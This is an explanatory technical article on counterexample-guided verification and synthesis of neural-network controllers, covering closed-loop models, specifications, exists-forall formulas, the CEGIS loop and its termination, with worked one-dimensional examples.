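# Counterexample-guided verification of learned controllers

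## Controllers, environments and what is to be proved

Counterexample-guided verification of learned controllers is a group of methods for proving that a controller obtained by machine learning, usually a neural network, keeps the system it controls within stated limits in every situation that a mathematical model allows. One program, the learner, proposes a controller. A second program, the verifier, then either proves that the controller meets its requirement or returns a concrete situation in which it fails. The next proposal has to handle that situation as well, and the process repeats until a proof succeeds or the computing budget runs out. The methods draw on control theory, the mathematics of feedback, and on formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Typical test cases are small and well understood, such as cruise control, collision avoidance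 between aircraft, and spacecraft docking.

### The closed loop

An adaptive cruise controller holds a chosen speed on an empty road and keeps a safe distance from any car in front. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide such problems into three models. The *plant* is the physical system under control, here the position and speed of the car. The *controller* is the function that maps the observed state to an action, here an acceleration. The *environment model* describes what the outside world may do. In this example, the car in front may speed up or brake, and the sensors may misread. Together, the three form the *closed loop*. In an artificial pancreas, the patient's body is the plant, the dosing algorithm is the controller, and meals and sensor errors come from the environment. The aim is to hold blood glucose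 between 70 and 180 mg/dl.

If time advances in steps, the plant is a rule f that gives the next state x′ from the present state x, the action u and the disturbance w:

x′ = f(x, u, w), where u = π(x)

and π is the controller. An *environment behaviour* is then a starting state together with a sequence of disturbances, and it fixes the whole run. Each action changes the state that the controller observes next, so a small error can feed on itself. That is why Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, hold that an analysis of a network's inputs and outputs alone cannot justify the safety of the system around it.

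A single number is enough to show all the parts at work. Let the state be x, and let

x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1 and u = −kx.

Without control, the state x grows by a fifth at every step, much as a balanced stick keeps tipping once it starts. The controller pushes back in proportion to x, with a strength k that the designer chooses. Every run that starts with |x| ≤ 1 must keep |x| ≤ 1 forever, which only some values of k achieve.

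### Where a learned controller comes from

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For a given input, every unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns for n units. The proportional controller above is a very small ReLU network, since −kx = −k·max(0, x) + k·max(0, −x).

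Reinforcement learning is a common way to find the weights. The designer writes a reward function that scores each step. The training algorithm runs the controller many times, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the weights to raise the average total reward. That average covers only the situations that came up during training, and it can be high even if the controller fails in a few of them. The controller can also collect reward in ways the designer never intended. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give this lack of guarantees as a main reason for bringing formal methods into robot learning.

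### Three readings of "every environment behaviour"

For Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, the central question is whether the closed loop behaves as desired "for all possible environment scenarios". People mean at least three different things by that phrase.

On the strictest reading, the disturbance may take any value within a bound at every step. In the example, w may be 0.1 for a thousand steps in a row, or may change sign whenever that does the most harm. The model assigns no probabilities to these sequences, so the controller has to withstand the one that an opponent with full knowledge of it would choose.

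A second reading treats part of the environment as an agent that makes its own moves. In the highway model of Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, a second car shares the lane. It may change its acceleration as often as it likes, while the car under control is sure to react only once every T seconds. The other car cannot reverse, exceed the speed limit or brake harder than a stated maximum. This differs from a plain bound because the permitted moves depend on the state: a car that has already stopped cannot slow down any further. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024), in *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, write such an agent as an arbitrary choice followed by a test that discards every choice the assumptions rule out. Some assumptions are unavoidable. If obstacles may appear directly in front of a moving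 car, no controller is safe. (Assumptions that rule out too much are the opposite danger, and a proof can go wrong there without anyone noticing.)

The third reading puts a probability distribution on the disturbances. The claim then includes a probability, for instance that the requirement holds for an hour with probability at least 0.999, and the proof techniques are largely different.

The choice of reading can reverse the verdict. Take k = 0.29, so that x′ = 0.91x + w, and start at x = 0. If w is uniformly random between −0.1 and 0.1, the state wanders with a standard deviation of about 0.14 and practically never comes near 1. If w may be anything within the bound, a steady 0.1 pushes the state past 1 at the 25th step. (Even in the random case the loop fails with probability 1 if one waits for ever, because every stretch of time has some minute chance of containing a fatal sequence.)

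### Specifications

A *specification* is a precise statement of which runs are acceptable. A safety specification requires that the state never enter a bad set, so any run that violates it does so at a definite moment.

Convergence specifications require the run to approach a target state and stay near it. In the example the disturbance never dies away, so no choice of k can bring x to exactly zero and keep it there. At most, the specification can require x to reach a band around zero and stay in it. With k = 1.2 the controller cancels the growth completely, giving x′ = w, so the state is within 0.1 of zero after one step. With k = 0.3 a steady disturbance can hold the state arbitrarily close to 1.

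A reach-avoid specification requires a system to reach a goal set while avoiding unsafe states. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define it by two conditions that must hold for every starting state. First, there must be a time step, no later than a horizon T, at which every state the loop could be in lies inside the goal set. Second, no state the loop could be in at any step up to T may be unsafe. The time step in the first condition can differ between starting states, but for a given starting state it must be the same for all disturbances.

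Safety does not imply that a controller reaches its goal, nor does reaching the goal imply safety. A car that never leaves the garage causes no collision, but it also never reaches its destination. The spacecraft study *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) shows why the exact wording of a property matters. In one counterexample, the original network steered the craft steadily away from its goal and turned it round only after many steps. A new reward function produced a network that heads for the goal more directly. Verification of this network succeeded, but the property proved was still too weak to establish that the craft ever arrives.

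The time span is also part of the specification. With k = 0.29 and a start at zero, |x| ≤ 1 holds for 24 steps under every allowed disturbance, but some allowed disturbance breaks the bound within 25 steps. Many closed-loop verification tools cover only a fixed span, in practice often a few seconds, whereas cruise control should be safe however long the trip lasts.

### Testing and proof

A *counterexample* is a concrete state or environment behaviour for which the controller violates the condition under examination. A *falsifier* searches for one. Finding a counterexample shows that the condition fails, but a search that finds none does not prove that it holds. To prove that, a verifier has to cover all cases. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) studies a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The researchers simulated the aircraft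 from nine starting positions across the runway, and in every run it stayed on the runway and settled near the centre. They treated this as support for their two safety properties, but not as a guarantee of either.

More runs would not have changed that, for a reason that a small construction makes plain. Start with u = −1.2x in the example, which is safe. Let someone test it on any finite number of runs of any finite length. The runs visit finitely many states, so some state c between −1 and 1 has a gap of width d on either side that no test touched. Now add to the controller the bump

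(1.2/d) · [max(0, x − c + d) − 2·max(0, x − c) + max(0, x − c − d)].

The bump takes three more ReLU units. It equals zero outside the gap and 1.2 at c. The new controller gives the same result as the old one in every test, but from c it sends the state to at least 1.1. Test results alone therefore cannot distinguish the safe controller from the unsafe one. A proof that uses them also needs some fact about what the controller does between the tested points.

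Training can deliberately produce bumps in such awkward places. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained networks to give wrong answers at 206 planted inputs and right ones nearly everywhere else, so that the usual attack searches would miss the errors. Random testing can also miss failures that nobody planted. With k = 0.29 again, and x and w drawn uniformly from their ranges, about one draw in 3,640 ends outside |x| ≤ 1 after one step, so a test of 1,000 independent draws finds no failure about 76% of the time.

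The planted counterexamples also served to test the verifiers. A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true of the mathematical model. It is *complete* if it always reaches an answer and never returns "unknown". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. SoundnessBench nevertheless exposed bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Incompleteness is more common. Many verifiers compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain the network's true outputs, and loose bounds may exceed the permitted limit even when no true output does. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes the result as a "don't know" state. A practical tool therefore has three possible answers, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) list in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* as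 "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the yearly competition for these tools awards 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gives none for "unknown" or a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it. This makes a counterexample easy to check, while a claim that none exists is much harder to check.

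### The example solved by induction

The requirement that |x| ≤ 1 for ever covers infinitely many starting states, disturbance sequences and steps. Induction reduces the steps to one, so the proof need not consider whole sequences. Selvaraj and colleagues give the general rule for loops, which requires a set of states that passes three checks: every run starts inside the set, one step from anywhere in the set leads back into it, and every state in the set is acceptable. In the example, the set |x| ≤ 1 passes the first and third checks by definition, because it is both the starting set and the permitted set. The second check requires a proof that |x′| ≤ 1 for every |x| ≤ 1 and every |w| ≤ 0.1. If that holds, the state is within the limits after one step, hence after two, and so on.

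Substituting u = −kx gives x′ = (1.2 − k)x + w. This is linear in x and w, so its largest absolute value occurs at a corner, where x is 1 or −1 and w is 0.1 or −0.1. That value is |1.2 − k| + 0.1. The one-step condition therefore holds exactly when |1.2 − k| ≤ 0.9, which means

0.3 ≤ k ≤ 2.1.

Outside this range the controller fails, because the corners are permitted starting points. With k = 0.29, the state x = 1 and the disturbance w = 0.1 lead to 1.01 because the push is too weak. With k = 2.2, the state x = 1 and w = −0.1 lead to −1.1 because the controller overcorrects. Four evaluations are enough for a proof here because linearity provides the information about points between the tests that was missing earlier.

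In other problems the permitted set may contain states that no run reaches, and the one-step check can fail at those states even though the closed loop is safe. One then has to find a smaller set that passes all three checks, which is what certificates are for. If a neural network π replaces −kx, the condition becomes |1.2x + π(x) + w| ≤ 1 for the same x and w, and the same induction still works. But π can be nonlinear between the corners, so checking the four corners is no longer enough, and the weights of π have to be found by search.

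## The exists-forall formula and the loop that solves it

Write θ for the controller's parameters, such as the weights of a network. The search is for one value of θ that works in every case:

∃θ ∀x ∀w φ(θ, x, w).

The symbol ∃ stands for "there is" and ∀ for "for all". In words, there is a choice of parameters θ such that, for every state x and every disturbance w, the condition φ holds. A statement with its quantifiers in this order is an *exists-forall formula*. In the running example θ is the single number k, and φ is the one-step condition

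if |x| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.1, then |(1.2 − k)x + w| ≤ 1.

Without the "if", a disturbance of 5 at x = 0 would count against every k, and the formula would be false even though good controllers exist. The formula has the same form when induction does not reduce the problem to one step, but x is then the starting state, w is the whole sequence of disturbances and φ is the specification of the entire run. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, point out that such formulas cover the search for robust control laws in highly nonlinear systems. They also cover optimisation, where the task is to find a point at least as good as every other point.

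### What the controller may know

The order of the quantifiers determines what information the controller can use to choose an action. Suppose the disturbance in the example can be as large as 1.5 instead of 0.1. For every x and w, the action u = −1.2x − w still gives x′ = 0, which satisfies |x′| ≤ 1. But this action depends on w, and a controller whose only input is x must choose u before w occurs. After that choice, x′ can fall anywhere in an interval of length 3, while the permitted interval has length 2. The statement is therefore true with ∀w before ∃u but false with ∃u before ∀w, which is the order the controller requires.

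A plan fixed in advance has the opposite defect of using too little information. With |w| ≤ 0.1 again and a start at x = 0, a plan that fixes all the actions u₀, u₁, u₂, … before the run can shift the set of possible states up or down but cannot shrink it. After n steps that set is an interval of half-width 0.5·(1.2ⁿ − 1), which is 0.993 for n = 6 and 1.29 for n = 7. No such plan can therefore guarantee |x| ≤ 1 for seven steps, whereas u = −1.2x guarantees it for ever.

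A feedback controller acts at each step with knowledge of the present state and none of the future. Written out in full, this is a game in which the two sides take turns:

∀x₀ ∃u₀ ∀w₀ ∃u₁ ∀w₁ ∃u₂ ∀w₂ …

Each action may depend on every variable to its left in the formula. The quantifier changes at every move, and this alternation makes formulas hard to decide. A controller removes the alternation because it is a function π that gives an action for every state, and so supplies all the values u₀, u₁, u₂, … at once. The game becomes ∃π ∀x₀ ∀w₀ ∀w₁ …, with a single change from ∃ to ∀. (Logicians call π a Skolem function.) For a safety specification, this loses no generality. If some strategy keeps the loop safe from a given state, then a suitable action exists at that state, and π can record it. The action need not depend on earlier states, because the plant's next state does not depend on them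 either.

Replacing ∃π with ∃θ can exclude every safe controller, because θ ranges over only one family of functions. For example, controllers in the family u = c apply the same action in every state. For starting states between −1 and 1, the possible values of x′ then span a length of 2.6, so no c is safe, although u = −1.2x is. If the exists-forall formula is false, the cause may therefore be the network's architecture, and another architecture might succeed on the same plant.

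The difference between fixed and reactive moves also matters when searching for a winning strategy for the environment. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) search for short explanations of why no system can meet a given specification. In their example, the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the system answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be greater than 1. If x is at least 2, the present y must be less than x. The environment plays 1 and then 2, so the second y must be a whole number greater than 1 and less than 2, which is impossible. These two moves win whatever the system does, so an exists-forall search with the players' roles exchanged finds them. For other specifications, the environment may have to react to the system's moves, so Rodríguez and colleagues add further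 quantifier alternations (∃∀∃∀), each marking a point where the environment observes the play so far.

### The finite-state ancestor

Logicians posed the same question decades earlier, mostly for systems with finitely many states. In *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Finkbeiner traces it to 1957, when Alonzo Church asked for a method that constructs a circuit from a logical description of its behaviour. The circuit reads an endless stream of input bits and must write an output bit after each one, before it sees the next. The inputs correspond to the disturbances and the circuit to the controller. Researchers now call this *Church's synthesis problem*, and the field that grew out of it *reactive synthesis*.

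Walukiewicz's *Synthesis with finite automata* gives a specification for which every input has a correct output, but no single circuit following the bit-by-bit rule produces a correct output for every input. The output must contain finitely many 1s if and only if the input contains infinitely many. Anyone who knows the whole input can comply by writing only 0s if it contains infinitely many 1s, and only 1s otherwise. Any circuit fails, however, on an input that stays at 0 until the circuit writes a 1, then contains a single 1, and repeats this pattern forever. The circuit has to write a 1 eventually during each run of 0s, because an endless run of 0s in both streams would violate the specification. Both streams therefore contain infinitely many 1s, which also violates it.

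The formal solution represents the circuit as a single object that is fixed before any input arrives. All finite input histories form a tree that branches in two at each bit, and a circuit labels every node 0 or 1. Walukiewicz writes the problem as ∃Z ∀Y, meaning that there is a labelling Z for which the inputs and labels along every path Y through the tree satisfy the specification. Z corresponds to θ, and Y to the disturbance sequence.

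J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between the circuit and its environment. Their theorem, as *The Church Problem for Countable Ordinals* presents it, is that one of the two players always has a winning strategy, that an algorithm can determine which player that is, and that the winner can use a strategy that a finite automaton computes. At the end of the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham added a plant, which is a finite automaton in their version. The task, which Walukiewicz also describes, is to find a second automaton, the controller, such that the two running together meet the specification.

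Church's problem was first solved in a logic whose formulas must be translated into automata, which can make the algorithm useless in practice. Finkbeiner notes that the size of the resulting automata is not bounded by any fixed tower of exponentials. Larry Stockmeyer, who discussed this translation in his 1974 thesis, thought every attempt at an efficient algorithm "foredoomed". Linear temporal logic, a simpler language built on words like "always" and "until", later reduced the growth to a double exponential. Infinite state spaces make the problem harder still. In *Counter Example Guided Reactive Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez study specifications that compare numbers at different times, such as a limit on how far a speed may change in one step, and the general problem is undecidable. Church had not restricted his question to finite-state systems,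 and *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) attributes that restriction to the work that followed Büchi and Landweber. Learned controllers raise his wider question again because their states and disturbances are real-valued.

Reactive synthesis also shows that a system can satisfy a loose specification without doing what the designer intended. Finkbeiner describes an arbiter, a circuit that grants two clients access to a shared resource. It must eventually answer every request and must never serve both clients at once. One correct solution ignores the requests and serves the clients in turn, though the designer may have wanted a circuit that responds to them.

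### Verification, synthesis and their cost

Put a definite controller θ̂ into the formula, and what remains is

∀x ∀w φ(θ̂, x, w).

Checking this statement is *verification*, while finding θ in the first place is *synthesis*. The verifier can work on the negation, ∃x ∃w ¬φ(θ̂, x, w), which asks for a counterexample. Now do the reverse, and fix a finite list of cases instead of the controller. The remaining question is whether some θ satisfies

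φ(θ, x₁, w₁) and φ(θ, x₂, w₂) and … and φ(θ, xₙ, wₙ).

That also has only one kind of quantifier, so fixing either side leaves an ordinary search. Synthesis is difficult because it requires doing both searches together.

Complexity theory makes this precise when everything consists of finitely many bits. The basic search problem, SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes a Boolean formula true. SAT is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in all cases. An exists-forall formula lacks even this quick check, because one must show that a proposed value of θ works for all 2ᵐ inputs of m bits.

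This two-quantifier problem is called 2QBF, for quantified Boolean formula with two blocks of quantifiers. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues noted that it is complete for Σ₂, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Σ₂ lies between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Formulas with unlimited alternation, like a game written out move by move, are complete for PSPACE. Σ₂ can be pictured roughly as a machine that guesses θ and then calls a perfect SAT solver once to determine whether a counterexample exists.

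One can remove the ∀ by writing a separate copy of the condition for each input, but a 32-bit input requires more than four billion copies, and a real-valued input would require infinitely many. For conditions built from polynomials, exact methods can eliminate the quantifiers, but Kong and colleagues describe their complexity as doubly exponential. These methods also do not handle functions such as sines and exponentials.

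### From sketches to the loop

Solar-Lezama and colleagues worked on a programming problem. A programmer often knows the general form of a fast routine but not the fiddly constants in it. In their language, SKETCH, the programmer writes the routine with holes, marked "??", and adds a slow but obviously correct version as the specification. One example isolates the rightmost 0 in a binary word, so that 10100111 gives 00001000. The sketch is

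~(x + ??) & (x + ??),

where ~ flips every bit and & keeps the 1s common to both words. The computer has to fill in constants that make the fast version agree with the slow one on every input, and here 0 and 1 do. If c stands for the constants, S for the sketch and P for the specification, the problem is ∃c ∀x P(x) = S(x, c). A neural controller fits the same description, with the architecture as the sketch and the weights as the holes.

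Their algorithm avoids the billions of copies by adding an input only when a candidate fails on it. It runs as follows in the notation for controllers.

1. Start a list E with one randomly chosen case (x, w).
2. The learner looks for a θ that satisfies φ for every case in E. If there is none, stop, because no controller in the family works.
3. The verifier looks for a case in which this θ violates φ. If there is none, stop and return θ.
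4. Otherwise add the counterexample to E and go back to step 2.

The loop's answer is correct whichever way it stops. If no θ works for the cases in E, none satisfies the full formula, because a θ that worked for all cases would also work for those in E. If the loop returns a θ, a sound verifier has proved the full ∀ statement for it. Every round in between adds a counterexample that rules out at least the candidate that failed, and often many others. With finitely many inputs, the loop must end because no input can enter E twice, but this argument fails over the real numbers.

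Each iteration requires two searches with one quantifier each, and Solar-Lezama and colleagues could use existing SAT solvers for both. The two-quantifier problem is still as hard in the worst case, where the list grows until it holds all 2ᵐ inputs. But each listed input is a known constant, which simplifies its copy of the condition, and the lists in their experiments stayed short. The loop needed 59 iterations for a routine that reverses the bits of a 64-bit word, which has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. The hardest test, finding 32,768 unknown bits of lookup tables for one round of the AES cipher, took 655 iterations and a little over an hour.

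*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) suggests that the loop needs few rounds because a small number of inputs usually covers all the corner cases. For example, a routine that deletes an element from a linked list can be tested with a deletion from the middle, one from each end and one from a list with a single element. A program of the given form that handles those is likely to handle every list. Across the benchmarks, the number of rounds rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of distinct candidates, at about one extra round for every 15 doublings, though the fit was moderate (R² of about 0.67). One benchmark was designed to be an exception. It replaced the addition of two 4-bit numbers with a table lookup, so each input revealed only one entry and the loop had to go through the whole input space. The method's speed therefore depends on an empirical regularity of useful programs.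 A neural network with enough freedom to behave differently in every small region of the state space could be more like the lookup table than the linked-list routine.

The 2006 paper calls the method "counterexample-driven". *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, by Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, uses the name *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS, and extends the algorithm to concurrent programs. "Inductive" here refers to generalising from examples, not to proof by induction over time steps. Solar-Lezama acknowledges the influence of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an older technique that uses counterexamples to improve a simplified model.

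### The running example in three rounds

For the controller u = −kx, the loop is short enough to follow by hand. It starts with an empty list, and the learner proposes k = 0, which means no control.

| Round | Candidate | Result of the check | Values of k that fit the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k = 0 | fails at x = 1, w = 0.1, where x′ = 1.3 | 0.3 to 2.3 |
| 2 | k = 2.2 | fails at x = 1, w = −0.1, where x′ = −1.1 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
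| 3 | k = 1.2 | proved, since x′ = w and so \|x′\| ≤ 0.1 | |

The last column comes from substituting the counterexample into the condition and leaving k unknown. With x = 1 and w = 0.1, the condition |(1.2 − k)x + w| ≤ 1 becomes |1.3 − k| ≤ 1, which holds for k from 0.3 to 2.3. Every value in that range, including 2.2, satisfies the learner's constraints so far. The second counterexample gives |1.1 − k| ≤ 1, or 0.1 ≤ k ≤ 2.1, and the two ranges overlap from 0.3 to 2.1.

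This is the same set of safe values that the corner calculation produced earlier. Two cases out of infinitely many are enough to determine it, because the other two corners are mirror images of them. From round 3 on, any value the learner could propose was safe. If it had happened to propose k = 1.2 in round 2, one counterexample would have been enough.

The number of rounds depends on which counterexamples the verifier returns. For k = 0, it could also have returned x = 0.9 and w = 0, where x′ = 1.08. This violation is small and excludes only values of k below about 0.09 or above about 2.31. The learner could then propose k = 0.1, fail again, and take many rounds to approach 0.3. Kong and colleagues address this by using a local search to move each counterexample to a nearby point where the violation is larger. In their experiments, this local search took less computation than another global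 search for a counterexample.

### When the learner is gradient descent

In step 2 the learner has to find a candidate that satisfies every case on the list or prove that none exists. When the only unknown is a number k, it can do this by intersecting intervals. The task is far harder for a neural network, and in one respect harder than verifying the network. The output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in the state once the weights are fixed, as they are during verification, but the learner has to solve for the weights, and the output contains products of them even when the state is fixed, because each layer multiplies the results of the layer before. The learner may also have far more unknowns than the verifier, since a plant may have half a dozen state variables and its controller thousands of weights. Most of the sketching benchmarks had more unknown bits than input bits, and learning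 took up most of their running time. A routine that counts the 1s in a 16-bit word took about 1,017 seconds to learn and 2.3 seconds to verify.

So the learner is usually *gradient descent*, the standard training method for networks. It works on a loss function that measures how badly the stored cases fail. For the running example a natural choice is

L(θ) = Σᵢ max(0, |1.2xᵢ + π(xᵢ) + wᵢ| − 1),

where the sum runs over the list E and the controller π depends on θ. Each term is the distance by which x′ overshoots the limit, so L(θ) is zero exactly when θ satisfies every case on the list. Training computes the slope of L with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step downhill, over and over.

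Gradient descent differs in principle from a SAT solver. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) describe CEGIS as a dialogue between a learner and an oracle, and they compare this kind of learning with ordinary machine learning. Formal synthesis looks for a candidate that agrees with every example, while ordinary machine learning minimises a cost and accepts a few remaining errors. Gradient descent is of the second kind and does not guarantee that L reaches zero.

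Training can fail to converge even in the one-parameter example. Suppose both counterexamples from the table are on the list, and training starts at k = 2.2 with a step size of 2. The condition for w = −0.1 is violated and the slope of L is +1, so k moves to 0.2. There the condition for w = 0.1 is violated and the slope is −1, so k moves back to 2.2. Training alternates between these two values forever, skipping all the safe values between them. A smaller step size fixes this particular failure.

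Gradient training can stop without satisfying the listed cases even when a solution exists. Suppose the controller is a single ReLU unit, u = −max(0, ax), with a = −1 at the start, and the list contains only x = 1, w = 0.1. The unit is off, so u = 0 and x′ = 1.3. A small change in a leaves the unit off, so the slope is zero and training stops at once. Any a between 0.3 and 2.3 would satisfy the case, and an exact solver would find one.

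A third failure can occur even when training minimizes the loss perfectly, because designers commonly add terms to the loss for comfort or energy use. In the earlier example of u = −kx with a single case, adding 2k² to discourage strong control makes the loss 0.3 − k + 2k² for k below 0.3. The overall minimum is 0.175, at k = 0.25, while the loss at k = 0.3, where the violation ends, is 0.18. At k = 0.25 the state still reaches 1.05, which is over the limit, and longer training would not change k. A larger weight on the violations would increase k, as would a margin that makes the loss positive before the state reaches the limit.

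The loop therefore loses two of its properties. First, a new candidate may fail on a case already on the list, and the verifier can then return the same counterexample again, so the round achieves nothing. Running every candidate on the stored cases first guards against this, and a few thousand network evaluations take little compute compared with a full verification. The second loss has no such remedy. If an exact learner finds nothing that fits the list, the family contains no suitable controller, but gradient descent can get stuck even when a suitable θ exists, perhaps within reach of a different random start.

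A controller that passes verification is as well proved as one from an exact learner, because the verifier checks the final θ against all x and all w, regardless of how training produced it.

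## When the loop stops, and why it may not in continuous spaces

A loop that stops gives a correct answer, but some loops run forever. The loop is certain to stop if there are finitely many cases or candidates and the learner is exact. Gradient descent is not exact, so it lacks this guarantee.

If there are N possible cases, the loop finds at most N counterexamples because, as with program sketches, no case enters the list twice. The loop also stops if there are finitely many candidates, even with infinitely many cases. Once a counterexample to θ is on the list, θ no longer satisfies every case on it, so the learner cannot propose θ again. With M candidates, the loop therefore ends after at most M rounds.

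In principle this covers every network on a real computer. But a network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 32,000 possible settings, which is too many for a useful bound. Choosing counterexamples more cleverly doesn't always help either. If N controllers each brake wrongly in exactly one of N situations, a different one for each, and one more controller never brakes wrongly, then every counterexample eliminates a single controller, and the loop may need all N. Jha and Seshia relate such cases to the *teaching dimension* of a class of candidates, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs to single out any member of the class. If only one candidate is correct, the loop needs at least this many examples in the worst case, and for some classes that is just one less than the number of candidates. They also prove that finding the shortest sufficient list of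 examples is NP-hard.

### A run that never ends

Over the real numbers, every counterexample is still new and still eliminates a candidate, but there can be infinitely many of both. The loop can run forever even on the running example, x′ = (1.2 − k)x + w with the limit |x′| ≤ 1. Suppose the learner always proposes the smallest k ≥ 0 that meets the limit at every counterexample so far, as a designer who wants gentle control might. Suppose also that the verifier fixes w = 0.1 and checks only positive states. Any k below 0.3 fails for all states between some threshold and 1, and the verifier returns the midpoint of that interval.

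At k = 0 the threshold is 0.75, since 1.2 · 0.75 + 0.1 = 1, and the verifier returns 0.875, which is halfway from the threshold to 1. Each state x on the list requires (1.2 − k)x + 0.1 ≤ 1, which means k ≥ 1.2 − 0.9/x, so the learner proposes k = 0.171. The threshold for this k is exactly 0.875, so the verifier next returns 0.9375.

| Counterexample | State x | Next candidate k | x′ from x = 1 under this k |
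|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.171 | 1.129 |
| 2 | 0.9375 | 0.240 | 1.060 |
| 3 | 0.96875 | 0.271 | 1.029 |
| 4 | 0.984375 | 0.286 | 1.014 |
| 5 | 0.9921875 | 0.293 | 1.007 |

After n counterexamples the candidate is k = 0.3 − 0.9/(2ⁿ⁺² − 1). This is below 0.3 for every n, so every candidate is unsafe and the loop never stops. The learner is exact, the verifier is sound and complete, and the safe values fill the whole range from 0.3 to 2.1. (In 64-bit arithmetic the run does end after about fifty rounds, because the format has no more numbers between the last state and 1. What the loop returns at that point depends on rounding.)

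The limit of this run, 0.3, is safe, so someone watching the numbers could guess the answer. In general, the limit may be unsafe. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives an example in which a single parameter θ must be at least as large as every x between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the θ closest to zero. The verifier returns 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, each of them a true counterexample. The candidates follow these values towards 1/2, but only a θ of at least 1 is correct.

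### Larger violations, margins and central candidates

The endless run occurs only if the verifier returns weak counterexamples. In the running example, the worst case is x = 1. If the verifier returns that state, the learner has to satisfy 1.3 − k ≤ 1, immediately proposes k = 0.3, and the proof succeeds. This controller has no safety margin, because x = 1 and w = 0.1 lead to exactly 1.

Adding a margin also makes the loop stop. Suppose the learner and the search for counterexamples both use the tighter limit |x′| ≤ 0.99, but the loop stops as soon as a candidate meets the original limit of 1. With the same halfway rule, k takes the values 0.178, 0.249, 0.280, 0.295 and 0.303, so the loop stops after the fifth counterexample, when k passes 0.3. Without the separate test against the original limit, k would keep getting closer to 0.31 and the loop would never stop.

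A still better approach is to give the tighter limit only to the learner and have the verifier look for violations of the original one. In the example, this takes four counterexamples and gives k = 0.304, and there is a general proof that the loop stops. Let m be the margin, and let L be a bound, valid for every candidate, on how fast the slack can change from one case to another. Each new candidate satisfies every old case with at least m to spare but violates the new case, so the new case must lie at least m/L away from every old one. A bounded set has room for only finitely many points that far apart, so the loop stops.

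This proof often gives a poor bound. In the example, m is 0.01 and L is 1.2, so the states on the list are at least 0.0083 apart, and up to 121 of them fit between 0 and 1. With five inputs instead of one, the same spacing allows about 25 billion. Also, because of the margin, if the learner finds nothing that fits the list, this shows only that no candidate has the margin. A controller that just meets the original limit may still exist.

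The learner can also guarantee that the loop stops by proposing candidates from the middle of the remaining range. Suppose k can be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the learner always proposes the midpoint of the values that satisfy the list. Each counterexample excludes the midpoint and everything on one side of it, so the range shrinks by at least half. Three counterexamples would leave a range narrower than 1.25, but the range must always contain the safe values, which span 1.8. The loop therefore stops after at most two counterexamples, however weak they are.

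This works in more dimensions if each case gives a linear constraint on the parameters, as when the controller is a weighted sum of fixed functions. The remaining parameters then form a convex set, and a cut through its centre of gravity removes at least 37% of the volume. The loop either finds a solution or shrinks the set until it cannot contain a ball of a chosen radius.

A *control Lyapunov function* is a function of the state that some available action can always reduce. The volume argument does not directly apply to the search for one, because the constraint at each state has the form "this action reduces it, or that one does", which gives a union of half-spaces, and such a union is not convex. If a rule or an existing controller picks one action for each counterexample, the constraints become linear again and the argument applies, but a failed search then rules out only functions that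 those actions reduce. There is no comparable trick for the weights of a network with several layers, because the weights multiply each other.

### Guarantees for neural networks

Boetius et al. study the loop as a way to repair a trained network that violates its specification. The loop searches for parameters that satisfy the specification with the smallest performance loss. An *optimal verifier* returns a counterexample with the largest possible violation, while an *early-exit verifier* returns the first one it finds. Whenever the loop stops, the parameters it returns have the smallest performance loss among all those that satisfy the specification (or among nearby ones, if the learner optimises only locally). This is because the learner minimised the performance loss under only some of the constraints, and adding the rest could not have lowered the minimum.

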